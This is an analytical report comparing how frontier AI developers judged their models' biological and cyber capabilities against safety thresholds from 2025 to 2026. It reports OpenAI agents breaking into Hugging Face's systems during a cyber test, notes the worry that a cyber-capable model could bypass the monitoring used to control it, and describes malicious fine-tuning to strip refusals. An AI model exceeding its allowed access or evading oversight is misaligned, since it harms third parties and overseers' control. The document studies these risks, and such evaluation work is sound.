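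LatchBio, an outside company, also gave Grok 4.6 biological tasks, some of which concealed a hazard, and found that its safeguards caused no mistaken refusals on LatchBio's other biology tests. In a summary of the results, xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. This compares well with rivals that block harmless research, but a model can score above 50% and still fail to refuse many hazardous tasks. The results also can't confirm that the underlying model is below a dangerous-capability threshold, because the test measures refusals.

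### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Filters like xAI's are little use on an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can't monitor their conversations or close their accounts. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests or to be better at biology. OpenAI therefore had to estimate what gpt-oss could do after an attacker had modified it.

OpenAI first ran its usual automated tests on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. As released, the model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber, or AI self-improvement.

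OpenAI staff then took the role of an attacker, using a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen tasks. The staff aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyber. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat, gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They did the same for cyber with hacking challenges.

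This is a tougher test than using a helpful-only model, because it tries to add ability as well as remove refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High, even when trained with OpenAI's own methods. Few attackers would have comparable expertise or computing power. But training methods improve and get cheaper, and OpenAI can't recall an open-weight model if someone later finds a better method, so the finding has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

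### o3 as the measuring stick

The fine-tuned model scored lower in biology than o3, which was below High, so gpt-oss was below High too. This conclusion depends on o3's classification, which OpenAI cast doubt on that same month by treating the similarly capable gpt-5-thinking as High.

Scoring below o3 may therefore not be enough to rule a model out. In the invented test from the first section, a model at the threshold scores 70 and the margin of error is 10 points. Suppose o3 scores 62, which is too close to rule out. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that scores 61 can't be ruled out either, because its true score could be as high as 71. If it scored 55, it could be ruled out, because its true score would be at most 65. So OpenAI's finding is safe if fine-tuned gpt-oss scored well below o3, but doubtful if it scored only just below.

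A precautionary designation would also have had much greater commercial consequences for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI could treat ChatGPT agent as High by adding monitoring and still sell the product. An open-weight model can't have that kind of monitoring, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing its parameters. OpenAI therefore had a stronger commercial reason to find gpt-oss below the threshold. It also had a stronger safety reason to be sure, because it couldn't correct a mistake after release.

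OpenAI shared an early draft of the study with several outside reviewers. One of them, METR (2025), examined whether the fine-tuning method could show that an attacker would be unable to reach High capability in biology or cyber. METR did not attempt to fully assess gpt-oss's abilities or evaluate the case for releasing it, so its review shouldn't count as an independent finding that the model was safe.

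### The comparison with existing open models

OpenAI also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers much more capability than the models they could already download. It ran its biology tests on other open-weight models, and on most tests at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them.

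This is a good argument about the effect of one release, because an attacker who can already get a nearly equivalent model gains little from another. It holds even if no single rival matches gpt-oss on every task, since an attacker can download several models and use the best one for each. OpenAI reports maliciously fine-tuning only its own model. If it tested the others as released, the comparison exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because attackers could fine-tune those too.

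But the argument can't show that gpt-oss is below High, because it compares the model with the open models of 2025, while the High threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. It also has the problem of small increments that OpenAI had identified in July, except that here the increments could come from different companies. Open models could cross a threshold without any one developer making a substantial advance.

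### DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Meta

The leading open-weight models of that summer included DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. OpenAI's result therefore probably applies to some of them, because any that matched gpt-oss on biology were as close to a threshold as gpt-oss was. None of the three companies had a published policy that required it to check how close its models were.

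METR (2025) listed the same twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in its March and December editions. Both lists include xAI, whose policy was still a draft in March, and Meta, which had released open-weight models. Neither includes DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Because METR counts only published policies, a company missing from its lists may still have tested its models privately, or published test results without a policy. The lists also don't cover any changes these companies have made since December 2025.

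Meta had a policy, but its reports gave no clear thresholds for individual tests, as Ho and Berg noted, so an outsider would have had trouble telling what result it considered dangerous. Still, unlike the three Chinese companies, Meta had at least made a public commitment that people could judge its releases against.

Outside testing can fill some of the gap. OpenAI's comparison was a biological evaluation of other companies' open models, and anyone with the parameters can do the same without the developer's permission, which isn't possible for Grok or Claude. But OpenAI was not a neutral tester, because higher scores for existing open models made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss. Outside testers can also only report results, not add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded.

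Developers may have been right on the evidence not to give these models a designation in 2025. gpt-oss was behind o3 even after fine-tuning, and other open models were mostly at a similar level. That reasoning gets weaker as open models improve. In xAI's August 2026 comparisons, Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's later open-weight model, completed 69% of a set of long software tasks, against 67% for Grok 4.6 and 74% for Claude Opus 5. On another set of software tasks it scored 48.1%, just behind Opus 5's 50%. A model can be strong at software and weaker at biology, but these results still make OpenAI's 2025 biology comparison a poor guide to the models people can download now.

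## Cyber capability: similar models under three sets of rules, 2025 to 2026

In biology, the companies reached different findings on similar models in 2025 mostly because they put the burden of proof in different places. The burden of proof also matters in cyber capability, which involves the same companies and many of the same models, but the companies rank differently on caution. Anthropic, which moved first in biology, had no cyber threshold in 2025 that required safeguards. OpenAI was the first of the three to treat a model as having reached a cyber threshold.

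### What the 2025 policies required

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), lists the cyber thresholds of eight developers. The table covers the three companies compared here, as their policies stood in summer 2025.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What the company must then do |
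|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | help with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to cut their cost to a tenth or less | add safeguards and review a safety case before general release |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Autonomy Level 1 | "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations with weak security | the same |
| OpenAI, High | remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | secure the model, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
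| OpenAI, Critical | find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, cyber operations | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | nothing tied to a safety level |

These descriptions are about how much cheaper, faster or more automatic an attack becomes, so help for a professional criminal group counts as much as help for a beginner. Most of the biological thresholds, by contrast, are about novices. Some other developers do specify the attacker in their cyber thresholds, such as Amazon, whose threshold covers a "moderately skilled actor".

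Google DeepMind's uplift threshold also contains a number, which none of the three companies' biological thresholds did. It requires a tenfold cut in cost, which is demanding. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on developing the means of entry, $30,000 on studying the target and $20,000 on avoiding detection. A model that does the first two jobs for free cuts the total from $100,000 to $20,000, only a fivefold reduction. A model stays below the threshold as long as attackers must still pay for work that made up more than a tenth of the original cost, however good the model is at everything else.

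To apply this reasoning, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked one or two experts per case to estimate the cost of each stage. It did not publish the estimates, so outsiders know how large a cost reduction is required but can't calculate whether a model achieves it.

OpenAI's requirements for High capability are broader in cyber than in biology because they also cover the company's own use of the model. OpenAI was concerned that a model good at breaking into systems might bypass the isolation and monitoring used to control it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment.

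Anthropic's policy described a worrying cyber ability but did not assign it a safety level. Jackson and colleagues enter "N/A" for Anthropic in the column for risk levels, which developers use to decide on escalation, restrictions or extra safeguards. Consistent with this, Anthropic justified the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 entirely by the CBRN threshold.

Anthropic still tested for cyber ability. In *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with the security firm Pattern Labs, it reported that Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach when an attempt failed, and judged that models were "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios". But Anthropic had no cyber threshold with safeguards attached, so no result could have put Opus 4 over one. Its later compliance framework sorts cyber risks into tiers that take account of how novel, persistent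 and automated an attack is, but according to Jackson and colleagues it doesn't explicitly link those tiers to thresholds.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an association of AI developers, finds an "emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds". A month earlier, Jackson and colleagues had called current approaches "fragmented and incomplete". Both descriptions are partly true. The companies worry about much the same things, chiefly automated attacks and the discovery of unknown flaws, but in 2025 they didn't agree on how much capability in either area was too much or on what a developer should do when a model reached that point.

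### Gemini 2.5, o3 and ChatGPT agent

In summer 2025, Google DeepMind reported a cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI placed o3 and ChatGPT agent below High. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report, states that the model had not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 but that later versions might do so within months. In response, the company planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The two companies' findings were closer than they sound, because OpenAI had no alert status and would have described a model in the same position as below High.

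Google DeepMind tested its models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. One suite measured whether a model could attack on its own, and the other, called key skills, measured abilities that real attacks depend on. The hard challenges in both suites were at the level of an experienced professional.

| Model | Autonomous suite, hard | Key skills, hard | Cyber Uplift Level 1 |
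|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 13 | 6 of 12 | alert, level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 of 13 | 4 of 12, after revisions | alert, level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | retired | 11 of 12 | alert, level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | retired | no figure | alert, level not reached |

Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised suite of key skills challenges, although the scores in the two reports suggest a decline. Between the reports, Google DeepMind had made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder. Comparisons between companies need even more care, since one company's own scores were not directly comparable after two months.

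OpenAI used a different set of more than 100 public challenges and found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3. It also tested whether either model could complete an attack from beginning to end on two simulated networks. Neither could, even with hints, but both succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code.

The two companies' challenge scores can't be compared directly, partly because their difficulty labels mean different things. Google DeepMind's easy challenges are at the level of a college student, which is OpenAI's middle category. OpenAI also focused on results without web browsing, to stop models from looking up solutions. After releasing o3, it replaced its challenge set, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new one. It therefore reran o3 on the new set, so its comparison between o3 and the agent is sound, but nobody ran Gemini on OpenAI's set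 or o3 on Google DeepMind's.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Both companies counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded at least once, but OpenAI's measure allowed 12 attempts and Google DeepMind gave Deep Think 50 on the hard key-skills challenges. If a model has a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, it has a 31% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 78% chance in 50. The same model could therefore score much higher under Google DeepMind's method.

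Neither company published the score that would have changed its finding. Google DeepMind's specialists also read the models' attempts before deciding, so outsiders couldn't have reproduced its decision from the scores alone. But both companies concluded that their models still struggled with realistic attacks, and the published results support this. There is no sign in this period of the disagreement seen in biology.

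### From alerts to High

Over the following months, Google DeepMind's models kept setting off the same alert, while OpenAI moved from below High to High.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 in September 2025. The test is now "additional expected harm at severe scale", the same as for the revised CBRN level. The company removed the tenfold reduction in cost, which was the threshold's only number. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new definitions as a way to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

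In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, nearly twice as many as the Gemini 2.5 models. It had found unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. The suite was now almost useless for showing that a model was below the level. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate complete multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them, and the company concluded that it was still below the level.

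The new challenges are a better test of whether a model can carry out an attack alone, but they are less informative about uplift, which includes help for human attackers. A model that gets stuck at the fourth stage of an attack fails the challenge, but it may still save a skilled person most of the work on the first three. Google DeepMind wrote that "full or partial automation" of key skills could reduce the resources an attack needs. A model could score 0 out of 13 whether it is far below the level or close to it.

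The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, reports greater cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* quotes the card, which again found that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the capability level. By then, four models in a row had set off an alert meant to warn that the next model might reach that level. The 2025 forecast may have been too pessimistic, or the new definition may have made the level harder to reach. As with the CBRN alert, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

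OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges also rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. OpenAI began planning and testing "as though each new model could reach" High. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cyber as a precaution. The launch drew a complaint under California law.

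OpenAI had followed the same sequence in biology, but the cyber decision is easier to explain from the published scores. OpenAI's cyber results had nearly tripled in three months, whereas ChatGPT agent had scored about the same as o3 on most biology tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI was treating its new programming model as High, while Google DeepMind was reporting an alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies had safeguards, so the practical difference was probably smaller than the difference in labels. But OpenAI's designation brought a fixed set of duties, unlike an alert.

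### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023, ran the same test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This avoids most of the problems of comparing companies' own scores. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid progress in cyber, with models going from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to half of them.

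One of the institute's harder tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. A newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview did better, but ten runs each are too few to establish that it was the more capable model. If each model had a 45% chance of finishing any given run, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Mythos Preview result also comes from a newer checkpoint, which may not match the version Anthropic first made available. The test does show that both models could sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish, and it gives no reason to think that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous than Mythos Preview.

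Yet only GPT-5.5 had a cyber designation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company assessed its previous models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. Anthropic had no equivalent label for Mythos Preview. The CB-1 and CB-2 categories it uses in 2026 cover only chemical and biological weapons.

The companies' designations suggested that OpenAI had the riskier model, but their release decisions suggested the opposite. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, largely so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available with safeguards.

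Anthropic's decision to limit access shows that a developer can respond to a dangerous capability without a formal threshold. Limited access may even have been the stronger protection, since people can't misuse a model they can't reach. But with a threshold, outsiders would have known why Anthropic limited access and what would have to change before it could expand it. OpenAI's High designation gave outsiders only a rough idea of why GPT-5.5 needed safeguards, but it committed the company to keeping them for as long as it offered the model.

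Developers also have a commercial reason to be slow to designate a model as having crossed a cyber threshold. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but many programmers and security staff need to find flaws in software, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will therefore block some legitimate customers. OpenAI accepted much of this disruption to customers with its next major model.

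### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used the same language in 2025. Before settling the question, OpenAI tightened security, monitored all agentic use of Astra, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further, stating that the model "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This is the clearest finding by any of the three companies that a model has a dangerous capability.

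The evidence for it was unusually direct. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

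Even so, the finding required judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to exploits "of all severity levels", while OpenAI's published examples concern browsers and one operating system. One can reasonably infer, but not confirm from these examples, that a model that can defeat some of the best-protected software in wide use could defeat much else. OpenAI was therefore willing to classify Astra as over the threshold on evidence that fell short of the full definition.

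It is less clear whether OpenAI did what it must do after a Critical finding. Its April 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. The company kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, four days before announcing the Critical finding.

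OpenAI can argue that it complied, because it introduced new safety and security requirements before restarting the run. But smaller-scale work had continued under stricter controls throughout, including after the company said it couldn't rule out Critical. Whether that was a breach depends on whether the duty begins when a company suspects a model is Critical or only when it concludes that it is. The framework applies the duty to a model that reaches the threshold and doesn't address one that might have reached it. *Path to Astra* describes the new protections but doesn't set a general standard that outsiders could apply to the next Critical model.

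OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and called it the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed". It limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

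Axios accurately describes this as the first time any model has posed a "critical" risk under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI applies the framework only to its own models, so this doesn't rule out a comparable model from a rival. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a category that would have let it make the same announcement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds lower "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but none for cyber, where the only formal level is still Uplift Level 1.

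Google DeepMind's most recent cyber finding before Astra was the alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model is seven months older than Astra and so a poor match in ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a better candidate, but its results on the UK test don't show whether it could defeat hardened systems as Astra did. If it could, Anthropic had no formal way to report that under its published thresholds.

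## Applying each developer's rule to the others' models

The biological findings of summer 2025 differ either because the models differed or because the companies' rules did. One way to tell is to compare the models on the same test or judge them by the same rule. If o3 and Claude Opus 4 do equally well on the same biology test, a gap in ability is unlikely to explain why only Opus 4 got stronger safeguards. If Anthropic's rule would have required protections for o3 too, the difference came from the rules. Public evidence allows only rough versions of these comparisons. The companies shared one biology test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but used different versions of it.

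### One virology test in several versions

Every version asks how to fix a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong. The versions differ in what counts as a correct answer and in how well people do:

- **Multiple-select.** Anthropic gave Opus 4 questions with several statements each. A model scores only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists average 22.1%.
- **OpenAI's set.** For ChatGPT agent, as for o3 before it, OpenAI used 350 questions from SecureBio on which people averaged 40%. It switched to a harder format, with a 22.1% baseline, in August.
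- **Single-choice.** Google DeepMind used an earlier version of the test for Deep Think, in which a model picks one answer.

The format has a large effect on the score. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only 33% of the time in the multiple-select format. If its accuracy on single statements rises to 90%, its score rises to 59%. Random guessing scores 3% in this format, compared with 20% in a single-choice format with five options. In the single-choice format, a model that is unsure about four of the options can also still pick the one it is sure of. A score of 40% is therefore much more impressive in the multiple-select format.

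GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat the human average of 40% on OpenAI's set. But TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects published scores, lists it at 19% on the VCT, below the expert average of 22.1%. A reader who saw only one of these results would be misled about the other. The difference in format may not be the only cause, because the questions and the people behind the two baselines may also differ.

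Some developers also leave out the questions with images, as xAI did for Grok 4. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, lists 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107. TakeOverBench lists 322 questions in the full test, so its length depends on the version. Scores on a shorter test are less precise. A score of 40% is uncertain by about 9 points either way on 107 questions, compared with about 5 points on 322.

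Prompting is another difference. Anthropic showed its models ten worked examples before each question, while other testers show none.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that beat the human baseline but got no designation (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively), so none of them treated the baseline as decisive. By spring 2025 nearly every leading model beat the virologists, so the baseline could no longer separate models that needed safeguards from models that didn't. The baseline also doesn't measure how much a model helps a novice. A model that answers an expert's well-phrased question may be less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask and can't spot a wrong answer.

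Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than the other two common public benchmarks because its questions target practical knowledge that is hard to look up, but they are sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this kind. They estimate that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their review predates Deep Think, for which expert judgement mattered more.

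### Scores from outside tests

A comparison is fairer when one tester gives every model the same version of the test. SecureBio and academic researchers ran such a comparison in spring 2025, and TIME and eWeek reported the scores. The table adds three models from TakeOverBench and compares each score with o3's.

| Model | VCT score | Source | Gap to o3 | Larger than the margin of error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
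| o3 | 43.8% | eWeek, TIME | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | TakeOverBench | 1 point | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6% | eWeek | 5 points | borderline |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | eWeek, TIME | 6 points | borderline |
| o4-mini | 37% | eWeek | 7 points | borderline |
| o1 | 35% | TakeOverBench | 9 points | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | eWeek | 10 points | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | TakeOverBench | 13 points | yes |
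| Expert virologists | 22.1% | eWeek, TIME | 22 points | yes |

eWeek attributes a score of 35.4% to "GPT-4", but this is almost certainly o1, which TakeOverBench lists at 35%.

The last column is an estimate because these sources give no margins of error. With 322 questions, the margin of error on the gap between two models would be about 7.5 points if their results were independent. It is probably 5 or 6 points, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. The table marks gaps between 5 and 7.5 points as borderline. SecureBio ran o3 ten more times for OpenAI's GPT-5 assessment and got 42.0%, which gives some reassurance about o3's earlier score.

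On these figures, o3 was clearly better at virology than the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, probably somewhat better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about as good as Opus 4.1.

Opus 4 is missing from the table, but its score was probably between the low 30s and 43%. The upper end comes from Opus 4.1, an update that Anthropic did not consider notably more capable, and the lower end from Sonnet 3.7, which Opus 4 beat only slightly in Anthropic's own tests. The Opus 4.1 figure is less certain because TakeOverBench cites SecureBio's spring paper for all its scores, but Opus 4.1 came out in August. The figure must therefore come from somewhere else, perhaps from Anthropic's own run with its ten worked examples. At either end of the range, Opus 4 does not score higher than o3, so Opus 4, which got the protections, was at best about as good at virology as o3, which didn't, and may have been worse.

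Two other studies tested several companies' models using the same procedure. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* ran each model ten times per test and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Contrary to expectations, prompting models to reason step by step made little difference, so differences in prompting may matter less than they seem to. But the study covers only models released up to April 2025, a month before Opus 4 came out.

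In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested o3, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a long virology task, with ten trials each. These include both models at the centre of the May split. However, the researchers scored refusals as zero, so a model with stricter safeguards could score lower regardless of its capability. Opus 4 had the strictest safeguards of the four.

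Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for the tests that mattered most to the companies' decisions. Ho and Berg give the example of o4-mini, which they consider broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies knows how it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. Independent groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, a research organisation, have tested models from several companies, but less often, and some of their reports don't name the models.

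### Four models under three rules

The table below applies each company's 2025 rule to four models. "Triggered" has a different meaning in each column:

- **Anthropic's rule** is triggered if staff can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold.
- **OpenAI's rule** is triggered if the company's leaders find that a model is High or decide to treat it as High.
- **Google DeepMind's rule** is triggered if a model sets off the CBRN alert.

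A cell is marked "triggered" or "not triggered" if the company applied its own rule to its own model. A cell for Anthropic's rule is also marked "triggered" if a rival had all the evidence on its own model and would not say that the model was below a similar threshold, because Anthropic's staff could hardly have shown that it was. Every other cell is marked "can't tell", with a best guess where the evidence allows one.

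| Model | Anthropic's rule | OpenAI's rule | Google DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | can't tell, probably triggered | not triggered | can't tell, perhaps not triggered |
| Claude Opus 4 | triggered | can't tell | can't tell, probably triggered |
| ChatGPT agent | triggered | triggered | can't tell, probably triggered |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | triggered | can't tell, probably triggered | triggered |

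Applying Anthropic's rule to o3 is the most important comparison because it tests whether the rule or the model explains the split in May. Anthropic's staff would have had to argue that o3 was safely below the threshold and would stay there through several months of improvements in technique. OpenAI undercut that argument when it described its models as on the cusp of High and forecast that they would soon cross the threshold.

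But Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite middling results on the long virology tasks, largely because of the planning trial and the red-teaming. There is no published planning-trial result for o3. Anthropic would probably have cleared o3 if novices using it had averaged 42% on their plans, as they did with Sonnet 4, but would have applied the protections if they had averaged 63%, as they did with Opus 4.

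The VCT is little help in guessing which, because Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on that test but slightly better in the planning trial. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first of Anthropic's long virology tasks, enough to count towards ruling the capability in. SecureBio later gave o3 a score of 0.830 on a virology design task, but the match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's score also covers laboratory protocols and takes the best of five attempts.

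"Probably triggered" is still the best guess for this cell, because Anthropic's rule requires the developer to prove safety. A strong trial result could have cleared o3, but a mixed result combined with OpenAI's forecast should not have been enough.

o3 did not trigger OpenAI's rule in April, but the result depends on the date, because by August OpenAI was treating the similarly capable gpt-5-thinking as High.

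The result for **o3 under Google DeepMind's rule** is harder to guess. Google DeepMind based the Deep Think alert mainly on red-teaming and general capabilities, and o3 had no published biological red-teaming in April. In general ability, o3 was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not set off the alert, and well behind Deep Think, which did. Its small lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro in virology probably wouldn't have been enough to set off the alert.

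**Claude Opus 4** would probably have triggered Google DeepMind's alert, because its red-teamers reported almost the same thing as Deep Think's. The case for an alert is weaker on general capabilities, where Opus 4 trailed the other models. OpenAI would probably have rated Opus 4 High under the standard it used in July, but probably not under the one that kept o3 below High in April.

**ChatGPT agent** would have triggered Anthropic's rule, because OpenAI was unwilling to say that the agent was still below High. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, at least in its main text, also covers deploying a weapon, so a model could reach High and remain below CBRN-3. But Anthropic's staff would have had to show that this was true of the agent, and nothing OpenAI published shows it.

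Google DeepMind's wording may describe the agent even better than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's experts expected the agent to be most helpful to people with laboratory experience, and Google DeepMind's threshold covers such people if they have few resources.

Deep Think would have triggered Anthropic's rule because Google DeepMind wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. By November, Google DeepMind had decided that the model had not reached it, so Deep Think might not have triggered Anthropic's rule then. If OpenAI had judged Deep Think in August, it would probably have treated the model as High, since it gave gpt-5-thinking that status partly to prepare for future models.

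Eight of the twelve cells apply one company's rule to another company's model. Only two of them can be filled from published evidence, both in Anthropic's column, because Anthropic's rule depends on whether anyone can make a good case that a model is safe. Outsiders can sometimes see that the developer could not make that case. The other two rules depend on the judgement of a company's leaders or on an alert threshold that the company keeps private.

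The evidence suggests that o3 and Opus 4 were judged differently because of the developers' rules rather than differences between the models. Opus 4 was not better at virology than o3, OpenAI's account of o3 reads much like a failure to rule out danger, and OpenAI later reached a different judgment about a model that was hardly different from o3. Sonnet 4 weakens this conclusion, because short questions could not distinguish it from Opus 4 but Anthropic's trial and red-teaming did. Those tests might also have distinguished o3 from Opus 4. Differences between the models explain more of the judgment about Deep Think, which was stronger than o3 on every general benchmark that Google DeepMind reported.

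### A laboratory trial with the models of mid-2025

In summer 2025 the companies were guessing how much language models help novices with laboratory work, which a study could measure. The largest such study appeared in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use language models and the internet, and half to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and four hours of general advice on using language models.

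The trial used the models at issue here. When it began on 26 June, participants could use Opus 4, Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, o3, o4-mini and some older OpenAI models. The researchers added GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. They don't list ChatGPT agent or Deep Think among the models available. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) were off. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the text that participants generated, Gemini 2.5 for 33% and Claude for 26%.

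The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of 77 did so with language models (5.2%) and five of 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. On the individual tasks there were hints of a benefit:

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | no significant difference |
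| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | 1.42 times as likely | baseline | 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |

People with language models also got further before they failed. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

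The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. With the actual rates so low, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The upper limit of 2.62 is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic treated as acceptable in its planning trial, but 2.62 refers to laboratory success and 2.8 to scores for written plans. Benefits on single tasks can also compound. If each of three tasks independently became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

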